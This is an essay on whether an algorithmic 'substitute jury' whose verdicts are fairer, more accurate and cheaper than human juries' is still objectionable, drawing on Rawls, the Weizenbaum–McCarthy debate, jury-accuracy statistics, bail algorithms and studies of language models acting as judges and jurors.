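# Whether fairer and more efficient algorithmic decisions are objectionable because no human made them their own

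## The substitute jury and the question it raises

In a jury trial, members of the public hear the evidence against a defendant and decide whether that person committed the offence. They need no legal training, and in English and American courts they ordinarily give no reasons for their verdict. They also make mistakes, take time and cost money. Since at least the 1970s, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether computers should make such decisions if they could make them better than people do. Much of that argument has been about whether computers ever could. Suppose a computer's verdicts were fairer, more accurate and cheaper than those of the jury it replaced. Would anything be wrong with using them, given that no juror reached them and many jurors would have rejected some of them?

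The substitute jury is a hypothetical algorithmic system that receives the evidence a jury would hear and issues the binding verdict in its place. The legislature has authorized this by statute, and everyone knows about it. In this invented example, a court tries 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 are guilty and 200 innocent. Human juries would convict 90% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, while the substitute jury convicts 95% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. Its errors fall no more heavily on one social group than on another, and it costs less to run.

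| Verdicts on 1,000 defendants | Human juries | Substitute jury |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 720 | 760 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 80 | 40 |
| Innocent but convicted | 40 | 10 |
| Innocent and acquitted | 160 | 190 |
| Wrong verdicts in all | 120 | 50 |

The substitute jury makes 70 fewer mistakes while convicting only slightly more people, 770 where juries would convict 760. The difference lies mainly in who those people are. One in 19 of the people juries convict is innocent, compared with one in 77 of those the substitute jury convicts.

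These totals don't determine how often the two would disagree. If the substitute jury errs only where a human jury would also err, it convicts 40 guilty people whom a human jury would have acquitted and acquits 30 innocent people whom a human jury would have convicted. The two then disagree in 70 cases, and the substitute jury is right in all of them.

If the machine's errors were instead independent of the jury's, the two would disagree in about 158 cases, and the machine would be wrong in 44 of them. In eight of those 44, the machine would convict an innocent person whom a jury would have acquitted. Those eight people would have an obvious grievance, and it may not console them that the same change spared 38 other innocent people from conviction. Any real system would probably produce some people in their position. Under the stronger assumption there are none, because the machine gives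 a wrong verdict only where a jury would have given one too. Anything that still seems wrong with the arrangement must then be something other than its mistakes.

### What "not adopted by the humans" can mean

The complaint that no human made the machine's verdicts their own could mean several things, and in the invented case it applies to different numbers of defendants depending on which is meant.

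The complaint may be that no human weighed the evidence about this defendant and arrived at "guilty". That is true of all 1,000 verdicts, including the 880 where a jury would have reached the same correct result.

The problem may instead be that no human adopts the decision. A person adopts a decision when they have authority over it, take it as their own on grounds they accept, and stand ready to answer for it. A human can adopt a decision that no human made. For example, a judge might read the machine's verdict, go through the evidence, become convinced and sign her name to it, though how much checking that would take is a difficult question. People can also help make a decision without adopting it. A juror who gives in to the other eleven late on a Friday has helped to make a verdict that she may never adopt. So if adoption is what matters, some human verdicts fall short too, and a machine's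 verdict could in principle qualify.

The complaint may instead be that the humans whom the machine replaced would have decided differently. This version covers only the 70 disagreements, and taken alone it is the weakest. Few people think a verdict is defective merely because another jury, hearing the same evidence, might well have reached a different one. Disagreement matters when it is a sign of error, and in these 70 cases the error is the jury's. A defender of the complaint can answer that the jurors had the authority to be wrong, and that replacing them with a machine took that authority away. But then the complaint is about who is entitled to decide, and it applies just as much to the 930 cases in which jury and machine agree.

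The distinction also affects what would count as a remedy. If verdicts need a human maker, the machine must be removed or limited to giving advice. It can keep producing verdicts if they only need someone to adopt them, as long as someone is in a position to do so.

### Complaints about results and complaints about procedure

An outcome-based objection is a complaint that decisions are wrong, biased, harmful or costly. A procedural objection is a complaint about how or by whom a decision was made, and it would still apply if the decision were correct. If we assume the verdict is right, a defendant can no longer object that "it convicts too many innocent people", but can still object that "nobody with any power over the verdict ever listened to me".

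Some objections may concern either outcomes or procedure, depending on the reason behind them. One example is the objection that nobody can follow how the system reaches its verdicts. The worry may be that its errors will go unnoticed, in which case good enough evidence of accuracy would answer it. Or it may be that a person whom the state imprisons deserves an explanation, which evidence of accuracy would not provide. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a law professor's thought experiment about artificial judges, Volokh (2019) argues that we should ask whether a system's output provides what we need and should not insist on any particular way of producing it. Yet he also expects that an artificial judge would have to publish opinions explaining its rulings, because bare results would not be credible. His reason for requiring explanations is outcome-based, though a convicted defendant might demand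 them on procedural grounds.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished several kinds of procedural justice, and his distinctions help to classify the criminal trial. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. The fair result is equal shares, and a group can get it by having one person cut the cake and take the last piece. The others will leave the smallest slice, so a cutter who wants as much as possible cuts evenly. This is perfect procedural justice because the standard for a fair result doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.

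Gambling is his example of pure procedural justice. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair. There is no independent standard for who ought to have won, so the players must actually play. One cannot just hand out winnings that the game might have produced.

The criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. As with the cake, there is an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant if, and only if, he committed the offence. But here no procedure is sure to meet the standard. A court can follow every rule in good faith and still convict an innocent man.

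He had good reason to put the trial there. If a trial were like a series of bets, "guilty" would mean only "convicted at a properly run trial", and it would make no sense to say that juries were wrong in 120 of the invented cases. Anyone who campaigns to free a wrongly convicted prisoner assumes that a jury can be wrong. A trial also differs from cake-cutting, because juries sometimes convict the innocent.

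Rawls's classification of trials as imperfect procedural justice establishes that the substitute jury can be more accurate than a human one, but not that a trial should be replaced by any better instrument for finding the guilty. A procedure can aim at a result it sometimes misses and still have to satisfy other demands. Rawls himself held that the rules of trials should serve the search for truth consistently with the other ends of the law. For example, courts may refuse to hear a confession that the police beat out of a suspect, even when other evidence shows the confession to be true. One explanation is that this rule improves accuracy over time by discouraging a practice that produces false confessions. Another is that the state owes suspects better treatment whether or not accuracy improves. Both explanations are consistent with a trial having an independent standard of success, so the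 classification doesn't settle which is right.

### Three cases for comparison

The substitute jury is more accurate than a human jury, it is not human, and it is not made up of ordinary members of the public. Someone who finds it objectionable might be reacting to any of these differences, or to something they haven't noticed, such as their own suspicion that the machine operates without the public's knowledge. Three further cases help to separate these possibilities.

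| Case | What settles the verdict | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Does the evidence bear on the verdict? | Does the public know and the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human jury | Lay people | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute jury | An algorithm | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panel | Trained people | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Coin-tossing judge | A coin | About 500, if it became the practice | No | No |
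| Secret clerk | An algorithm | 50 | Yes | No |

In the expert panel case, a statute replaces the jury with trained human fact-finders who are exactly as accurate as the machine and make the same mistakes. The panel differs from the machine only in being human, so someone who objects to the machine but would accept the panel cares that a person decides. Someone who objects to both has a concern that isn't specific to machines, perhaps that ordinary citizens should have a part in punishing their neighbours.

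The coin-tossing judge sits without a jury, ignores the evidence, tosses a coin and happens to reach the right verdict. This case separates the correctness of a verdict from the grounds for it. Even a guilty defendant whom the judge convicts this way seems to have a complaint, although he got the verdict that the law prescribes. The complaint may be about risk. An innocent person before this judge has a 50% chance of conviction, and it is wrong to expose anyone to that. By this standard, the substitute jury is better than the human one, since an innocent defendant's chance of conviction is 5% rather than 20%. Alternatively, the complaint may be that nothing the defendant did or failed to do affected the court's decision. It is less clear whether this complaint applies to the substitute jury. Its verdicts, unlike a coin's, vary with the evidence, so the dispute is about whether an algorithm's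 way of depending on the evidence is enough like having a reason.

The secret clerk works in a courthouse that still uses human juries. She runs each case through the algorithm and, before anyone reads out the verdict, replaces the jury's slip of paper with the machine's. The verdicts match those of the substitute jury in all 1,000 cases, and in 930 of them the human jury had reached the same verdict. Most people would still call the swap a serious wrong, because the clerk deceives people and has no authority to act. The jurors believe they have decided when they have not, and they may have to live with verdicts they voted against. The statute that set up the substitute jury involves no such deceit. If a person's unease about machine verdicts is really about conduct like the clerk's, open legislation ought to relieve it. Unease that persists after the legislature has voted and the public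 has been told has another source.

### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and D'Amato

The modern dispute grew out of a program that imitated a psychotherapist, written in the mid-1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. It used fairly simple rules to turn many of a user's typed remarks back into questions. In the law professor Anthony D'Amato's retelling in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked with it. Some psychiatrists looked forward to a system that would treat several hundred patients an hour.

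Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he set out to say which tasks, including judging, people should keep from computers. In a passage that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but says they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection is purely procedural, since it concedes that the result may be correct. It is also very close to a claim about adoption, namely that nobody can properly take a verdict as their own if nobody should accept its grounds.

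In the same passage, Weizenbaum gibes that computers can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than people can. A machine that is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 is more reliable than a coin flip, so the gibe has force only as a criticism of the grounds for the machine's decisions. Weizenbaum says that these grounds are *necessarily* unacceptable, but he goes on to argue that since we cannot *now* make computers wise, we should not *now* give them work that demands wisdom. These claims are in tension, because the second would no longer apply if computers became wise.

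John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote a hostile review, and the two men exchanged replies in April 1976. They argued about psychotherapy rather than the courts, but their arguments apply to both. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) claimed that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of experience from ours, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, though he denied setting any limit to how intelligent it might become. He also held that a machine therapist would be objectionable even if it "cured" people. He wrote that lobotomy also cures certain disorders, and asked how it harms the patient and the surgeon. He feared that a patient handed over to a machine would come to see himself as an object.

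McCarthy (1976) answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He rejected the argument from alien experience by pointing to people who can neither see nor hear, yet come to views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. He also said that if a lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure the patient at all. This turns a dispute about the harm done by a cure into one about whether there was a cure. The same move can be made whenever a complaint seems to survive a good outcome, by widening the description of the outcome to include the complaint. In a court, one would say that a verdict which leaves the defendant feeling like an object is to that extent a worse verdict. McCarthy thought work on a machine therapist was premature, but he saw no barrier in principle. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round* (1986),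 he still placed no limit on how far people might one day build an understanding of human beings into a program.

The reply to Weizenbaum can count the harm as part of the outcome only if the harm is real, and D'Amato pressed hardest on who must show that it is. He argued that most people who need a therapist cannot afford one, so they must often choose between a machine and nothing. Those who would forbid the machine should therefore show that it does considerable harm, and Weizenbaum had not. D'Amato saw that this argument from scarcity does not apply neatly to courts, because litigants do not pay the judge. It also does little to support the substitute jury, since its defendants would otherwise get a human jury.

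For courts, D'Amato had a different argument, which started from the old ideal of rule by law rather than by persons. He asked what is lost when a judgment is no longer human. "Is human judgment just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion, or bias?" A judge may unknowingly favour litigants with a deferential manner, whereas a computer will do so only if someone programs it to. On this view, the absence of a human is one reason to favour the decision. The argument is strongest against the human failings he lists, but it leaves open whether judgment contains anything else, a question D'Amato, to his credit, kept asking.

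D'Amato imagined a lawyer typing the facts into a computer, which would compare them with past cases and return a number that would be positive if the plaintiff wins, negative if the defendant wins, and close to zero where the law is divided. A higher court could review close cases, such as those scoring between −0.05 and 0.05. He proposed starting with preliminary matters such as jurisdiction and choice of law, where parties spend fortunes and an occasional mistake does little damage. Juries would still find the facts, because no computer then in prospect could tell whether a witness's story was true. The substitute jury reverses this division of labour by having the machine find the facts.

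He also listed drawbacks. Precedent would stop developing, whole fields of law would become dull, and a machine without empathy might produce bizarre rulings on the substance of a case. He also mentioned "a sense of dehumanization", which treats dehumanization as a feeling that litigants may or may not have, to be weighed against the savings. Weizenbaum thought it was something that could be done to a person. If he was right, a defendant could be dehumanized without feeling it, and a survey that found litigants satisfied would not show that none had been dehumanized.

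D'Amato thought criminal cases were the worst place to begin. He wrote that when a person is on trial for his life, the right decision always seems preferable to a cheaper or faster one. Public resistance would be extreme. There would also be constitutional problems in the United States, because the right to a jury has a disputed history of nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant even though the law requires them to convict. A computer that must follow the law could never offer that safeguard. In the invented case, the table counts human juries' acquittals of 80 guilty defendants as mistakes, but some of those jurors may have believed all the evidence and refused to apply the law.

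## What it means for an algorithm's verdicts to be more just, and how far this can be shown

The comparison between human juries and the substitute jury depends on a list of the defendants who were guilty, which no real court has. It also treats "fairer, more accurate and cheaper" as a single improvement, but a system can gain on one of these while losing on another.

### Qualities that can come apart

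Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a crude measure on its own. Because 800 of the 1,000 invented defendants are guilty, a machine that convicted everybody without looking at the evidence would be right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the human juries.

It also matters which mistakes a system makes. Suppose a severe machine convicts 99% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent.

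| Per 1,000 defendants | Wrong verdicts | Innocent but convicted | Guilty but acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human juries | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Substitute jury | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Severe machine | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Convicting everybody | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The severe machine makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the juries, yet it convicts ten more innocent people. It does less harm overall only if a wrongful conviction is less than 7.2 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. According to an old legal maxim, it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Anyone who takes that ratio literally should prefer the juries to the severe machine. The substitute jury avoids this problem because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

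The algorithm's errors also fall no more heavily on one social group than on another, but this could mean at least two things. Suppose the defendants belong to two groups of 500, A and B, and more of those in Group B are innocent, perhaps because the police arrest people in that group on weaker grounds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 460 | 340 |
| Innocent defendants | 40 | 160 |
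| Guilty and convicted (95%) | 437 | 323 |
| Innocent but convicted (5%) | 2 | 8 |
| Convictions that are wrong | 1 in 220 | 1 in 41 |

An innocent person has the same 5% chance of conviction in either group, so in one sense the machine treats the groups equally. But a conviction in Group B is about five times as likely to be mistaken. The machine could make convictions equally reliable only by giving the groups different error rates. Any fallible human court faces the same conflict when a larger share of one group is guilty.

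Consistency means giving the same verdict on the same evidence. It has some value, since two people in identical positions can reasonably ask why only one of them is in prison. But consistency alone doesn't make verdicts just, because a machine that convicted everybody would be perfectly consistent. Different juries also make different errors, whereas one system used in every courtroom will keep making the same error in the same kind of case. That makes the error easier to find and correct, but until it is corrected, it is much worse for defendants with that kind of case.

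A system that applies the law more exactly may also leave less room for mercy, since juries sometimes use nullification to spare a guilty person when a conviction would seem cruel.

Cost bears on justice because it affects who gets a trial. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, argues in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) that because most American defendants take plea bargains and never see a jury, a machine trial should be compared with no trial at all. D'Amato's argument from scarcity applies better to these defendants than to those who would otherwise get a jury.

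### The missing answer key

Anyone can measure a system's cost and consistency. Measuring its accuracy, or its error rates for different groups, requires knowing which verdicts were right, and courts seldom find out. DNA tests have exposed wrongful convictions even in death penalty cases. But such cases are unusual, and Spencer (2006) points out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that generalizing from them to ordinary trials is difficult.

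Spencer, a statistician, also separates two meanings of "correct". Suppose a man committed a burglary but the prosecution has little evidence against him. By the legal standard for juries, an acquittal is correct because the prosecution did not prove the charge, but an observer who knew all the facts would call it wrong. The invented table uses the observer's standard, so some of the 80 acquittals it counts as errors by human juries may be the verdicts the jurors should have given.

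In other trials, the facts would not be enough to determine the right verdict. When a defendant claims self-defence, the jury may have to decide whether a reasonable person would have been as afraid as the defendant was. An answer key for that case would have to include a moral judgment, and people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about that judgment. This is normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what ought to be done even when the facts are known.

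Without a key, a developer may train a system on the verdicts of past juries. The system then learns to agree with juries, even where they were wrong. In the invented case, a perfect imitation of the human juries would agree with them in all 1,000 cases and repeat all 120 of their mistakes. The substitute jury makes fewer mistakes but agrees with the human juries in at most 930 cases. A developer who ranked systems by agreement would therefore choose the imitation over the more accurate substitute. If past juries had been harsher on one group, the imitation would be too.

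Researchers can still learn something about accuracy without knowing the correct verdicts. When two decision-makers give different verdicts on the same case, at least one must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement is some evidence of the rate of error. Researchers can also check whether verdicts change with a detail that should make no difference. If they do, something other than the evidence is affecting them.

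### How often human juries are wrong

Spencer used the first of these methods. His data came from a project that Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues describe in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*. Judges in 290 trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and the Phoenix area in 2000 and 2001 said how they would have decided the cases that juries were trying. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of them, close to the 80% that Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in trials from the 1950s. Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time by chance, which makes these figures less impressive.

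The simplest version of Spencer's estimate assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If judges and juries agree 77% of the time, *p* is 87%, which means about one verdict in eight is wrong. The equation has a second solution, 13%, in which judges and juries agree mainly because both are usually wrong. The agreement rate alone cannot rule this out, and Spencer chose 87% knowing that it might be too high.

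The 87% estimate of jury accuracy may also be too high because judge and jury see the same evidence. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead both, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. Spencer therefore treats 87% as a ceiling, as long as judges are at least as accurate as juries. If judges were ten percentage points less accurate, the estimate for juries would rise to 92%.

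To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer fitted a more elaborate statistical model that also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. In one version, 72% of defendants are guilty, juries convict 25% of the innocent and acquit 14% of the guilty, and judges would convict 37% of the innocent and acquit only 2% of the guilty. Out of 1,000 such defendants, juries would convict about 70 innocent people and acquit about 101 guilty ones, while judges would convict about 104 innocent people and acquit about 14 guilty ones.

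| Per 1,000 defendants | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent but convicted | 70 | 104 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 101 | 14 |
| Wrong verdicts in all | 171 | 118 |

On these figures, replacing juries with judges would prevent 53 mistakes but lead to 34 more innocent people being convicted, so the judges resemble the severe machine. Spencer quotes Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court, who thought it far worse to convict an innocent man than to free a guilty one. By that standard, the less accurate juries may be the better choice.

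But the evidence for this trade is weak. The estimated difference in how often judges and juries convict the innocent is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, so there may be no difference. The trials were not a random sample, even of the four places they came from. The model also has no data on who is innocent. It estimates this from patterns of agreement, so it may classify some guilty people with weak cases against them as innocent.

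One could repeat the exercise with a machine in place of the judge, provided the machine had not learned from jury verdicts. A machine that imitated the jury perfectly would always agree with it, so the simple formula would give both an accuracy of 100%.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied the effect of the jury pool's racial makeup, which should make no difference to verdicts. Juries selected from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one black member, the gap disappeared.

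A gap in conviction rates alone does not establish bias, because the evidence against one group might be stronger. But adding a black member to the jury pool does not change what any defendant did. If the pool's make-up is unrelated to which cases are tried, the finding therefore shows that some verdicts depended on who was in the pool. It does not show which verdicts were wrong. All-white pools may have led to the conviction of innocent black defendants, the acquittal of guilty white defendants, or both.

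Anwar and colleagues also report that the effect is much larger than a simple comparison of conviction rates with the race of seated jurors would suggest. This is probably because lawyers can remove some potential jurors and may do so with the particular defendant in mind, which makes the seated jury a poor guide to the effect of race.

### Bail decisions and their partial answer key

When a judge releases an arrested person before trial, the court later learns whether that person came back and whether the police arrested them again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, gives this as a reason to study such decisions. Failing to appear in court is a fairly clear event, while the legal correctness of a judge's opinion is very hard to measure.

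But outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges released. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have fled. We can't safely assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same criminal record, because the judge may have noticed something the record left out, such as a gang tattoo, the example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give. A comparison that ignored such signs would make the algorithm look better than it is. However, judges may also respond to a defendant's demeanour or their own tiredness, which are poor guides to risk. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, since it depends on what the police do as well as what the released person does.

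The best-known comparison is a simulation that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They then compared real judges' decisions with simulated releases based on the model's predictions. Because the releases were simulated, the study could show only what might happen if a court used such a model.

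The evidence since then has been mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that neither humans nor algorithms consistently predict better. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions, where judges often override them. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and simulations have produced conflicting results on whether machine learning does better.

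One review measured how well six bail tools separate people who go on to fail from people who don't. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who fails than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than chance, but they would still rank roughly three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

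A bail decision can be partly checked against what the defendant later does, but a criminal verdict usually can't be, because it concerns a past event that people still dispute. Nothing a defendant does after an acquittal will normally reveal whether he committed the crime.

### Language models as judges and jurors

Until recently, no computer could read a trial transcript and give a verdict with reasons. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, can now do this easily. Researchers have tested them on cases that people had already judged, but the researchers still need a way of grading the models' verdicts.

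In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that had earlier been given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students. The judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions in several ways to make the model decide more like the judges, but failed.

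D'Amato would probably have counted this in the machine's favour, given his complaints about bias in human judges. Posner and Saran disagree, arguing that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because it lets them depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, reproduces the passage. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

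That inference judges which decisions are correct by the professional standing of the people who made them. It is reasonable to expect experienced judges to know things that students don't, but experience might also have taught them to indulge their sympathies. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also concerned a point of law on appeal, so it provides little evidence about deciding whether a witness is lying.

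A later study of sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared three families of models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this closeness to the average as a sign that the models were closer to any plausible correct sentence.

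But a model can be closer to the judges' average than the judges are and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose the right sentence is ten years, one judge gives four years and another gives eight. Their average is six, and each judge is two years away from it. A model that always gives five years is only one year from the average, so it passes the test. It is still five years from the right sentence, while the judges are four years away on average. Closeness to the human average is good evidence of accuracy only if the average is close to the right sentence, or if the model doesn't tend to err on the side of the average that is farther from the right sentence.

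Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, came closer to testing a substitute jury. They gave the materials from an experiment with human mock jurors to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The researchers varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (five, 20 or 35 years). The models gave 2,304 verdicts across the 24 resulting versions of the case.

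The models convicted in 21% of their verdicts, compared with 49% for the human mock jurors. Yet the models rated the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, averaging about 64 out of 100 against the humans' 59. The models seem to have applied a higher threshold for conviction. That may be a better reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", but the trial was fictional and nobody can say whether the defendant was guilty, so neither conviction rate can be shown to be correct.

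The models' ratings varied far less than the humans', with a standard deviation below 12 points for every model and between 22 and 32 for the humans. Some of this difference comes from the design. Thousands of answers from three models are more like three people answering repeatedly than like a crowd of different jurors. The researchers also chose the setting that controls how random each model's answers are. Sun and colleagues caution that consistency is valuable only if the decisions are accurate and fair.

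Because the experiment changed one detail at a time, it could detect bias without a known correct verdict. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a white defendant as for a black one, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. The human mock jurors were also harsher on white defendants. The number of accusers had by far the largest effect, with the odds of conviction about 18 times as high for five accusers as for one.

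Sun and colleagues count this last effect as a bias, and courts often keep other allegations from a jury for fear that it will convict the defendant for his character. But five people who independently accuse the same man may well provide stronger evidence than one accuser does. Calling the model biased assumes that the number of accusers ought not to matter, and that assumption is much easier to make about race.

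Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 newer models on 500 invented cases, which a language model wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, for a total of 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors tended to be harsher on defendants from backgrounds unlike their own and more lenient towards those like themselves. Their politics also strongly affected how serious an offence they convicted the defendant of.

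These results are better evidence of how well models play a part than of how they would decide without one. But they show that a machine's verdict can depend on choices made by whoever sets it up, including the choice of model. Wu found that a defendant's statement to the court lowered the average severity of verdicts by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 15 under Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it by 0.59 under Qwen3. A defence lawyer might therefore care as much about the choice of model as lawyers now care about the choice of jurors. Wu's cases were deliberately controversial and have no known right answers, so the study cannot show which model was the better juror.

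On 24 October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina staged a mock trial based on a real juvenile case, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The three systems received the testimony and arguments as text. A 17-year-old black student was accused of helping to rob a white schoolmate by standing menacingly behind him while someone else demanded money. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, but after several rounds of discussion all three systems voted to acquit, because the boy's presence did not prove that he meant to help. In the real case, the judge convicted the defendant and the state's court of appeals upheld the conviction.

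The mock trial does not show either that the machines corrected a racist verdict or that they missed something a person would have seen. It was a single case, with students in place of the original witnesses, and a single judge rather than a jury had decided the real one. Kennedy, who designed the simulation, had been the real defendant's lawyer, so the machines received the facts through someone who had argued one side of the case.

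UNC School of Law's account also includes an observation by the philosopher Matthew Kotzen that matters more than the acquittal. The models gave confidence scores of around 0.55 and described themselves as undecided. If 0.55 means a 55% chance of guilt, a juror who understands reasonable doubt has no reason to be undecided and should acquit. The models may therefore have discussed the standard of proof fluently without applying it.

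Some of the models in these tests date from 2024, and their much more capable successors may well avoid particular biases or handle the standard of proof better. But greater capability does not supply the right answers to the test cases. Researchers can make some progress by staging events, so that they know what happened, and having both people and machines judge the recorded testimony. Even then, witnesses who face no punishment for lying may behave differently from witnesses in a real trial.

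### Treating like cases alike in an unjust society

All of this assumes that one can ask whether a verdict is right separately from asking whether the procedure was fair. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, put that separation under pressure. They argue that an accurate algorithm can be unfair as a procedure because of the society in which people use it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

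1. A just procedure treats like cases alike.
2. Which cases are alike depends on what is morally relevant. Where institutions and social practices hold some groups back, the effect of that injustice on a person is morally relevant.
3. An algorithm built for predictive accuracy ignores why people have the features it uses, so it treats people alike who are relevantly different.
4. Working out which differences matter takes moral deliberation, and only human beings can do that.
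5. It is therefore unjust to leave such decisions to the algorithm alone.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's main example is a mortgage lender that uses an algorithm to predict whether applicants will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district where lenders once refused to lend to black residents, and which still has poor schools and a polluting highway. Another applicant has faced no such disadvantage but is just as likely to default. The algorithm predicts each risk correctly and rejects them all. It has treated equal risks equally, but according to Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach it has not treated like cases alike, because injustice explains only some of the risks.

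Hiding the applicants' race from the algorithm would not help, because other information can stand in for it. Neighbourhoods that lenders once shunned tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter, so even average temperature partly reflects past discrimination. Removing race also makes it harder to see how much it affects the results. More sophisticated mathematical tests of fairness exist, but somebody still has to decide which people count as similar before applying them.

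If the argument is right, nobody can certify a procedure as fair before considering its results. Judging whether it treats like cases alike already requires a view about which differences between people are relevant to justice.

The argument fits loans better than verdicts. A loan decision is about how to treat someone in future, so it is reasonable to ask whether past injustice should entitle an applicant to better terms. A verdict is mainly about what someone did, and two people who committed the same robbery are alike in that respect, however different their childhoods. Injustice can distort the evidence, for example when police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another. But if innocent people are convicted as a result, the objection is that the verdicts are wrong, and a sufficiently accurate system would avoid that. The argument is stronger when a court must decide how severely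 to punish someone, or whether to excuse them.

The problem also may not be specific to machines. A panel of human experts who considered only the risk of default would make the same mistake as the algorithm, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say their reasoning extends to other procedures. Only their fourth premise is specific to machines, and in a note they qualify it by assuming that only humans can deliberate morally until trustworthy artificial general intelligence exists. The premise could therefore stop being true, like Weizenbaum's warning about what computers could not *now* do.

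Part of their case, that an official is negligent if she decides how to treat someone solely on the basis of an algorithm's output, applies even when her decision is correct. This objection is strictly procedural, like the complaint against the coin-tossing judge. But it is an objection to a careless official, and no official reviews the substitute jury's verdicts. If anyone is negligent there, it is the legislature, and only if it failed to ask what information the system leaves out.

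### Codified and equitable justice

Posner and Saran's contrast between a model that follows precedent and judges who respond to sympathy raises a different difficulty, because there is more than one ideal of justice. The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish two. In codified justice, officials set the rules in advance and apply them the same way to everyone. In equitable justice, a judge considers the particular person and may soften or adapt a rule that would work badly in that case.

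Accuracy against a fixed standard, consistency and low cost are easier to define under codified justice, so a comparison that scores humans and machines on these measures favours codified justice before anyone has argued for it. A judge who departs from a rule for a good reason will look inaccurate, and two judges who give different weight to an unusual hardship will look inconsistent.

A defender of equitable justice can go further and deny that there is always a right answer independent of how the case is decided. In a hard case, a result may be just partly because a conscientious person reached it after considering the defendant's circumstances. That part of a trial would resemble Rawls's fair bets more than his cake, since the justice of the result would depend partly on the process that produced it. It would then make no sense to ask whether a machine could reach the same result more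 reliably by other means.

One reply is that discretion can harm people as well as help them. A juror who can soften a rule for one person can decline to soften it for another, and people may find it easier to sympathize with defendants who resemble them. The results on jury race don't show what anyone was thinking, but a 16-point gap that depends on who is in the jury pool is hard to describe as attention to individual circumstances. Equitable justice needs judges who respond to the right circumstances, and how often people do this is an empirical question.

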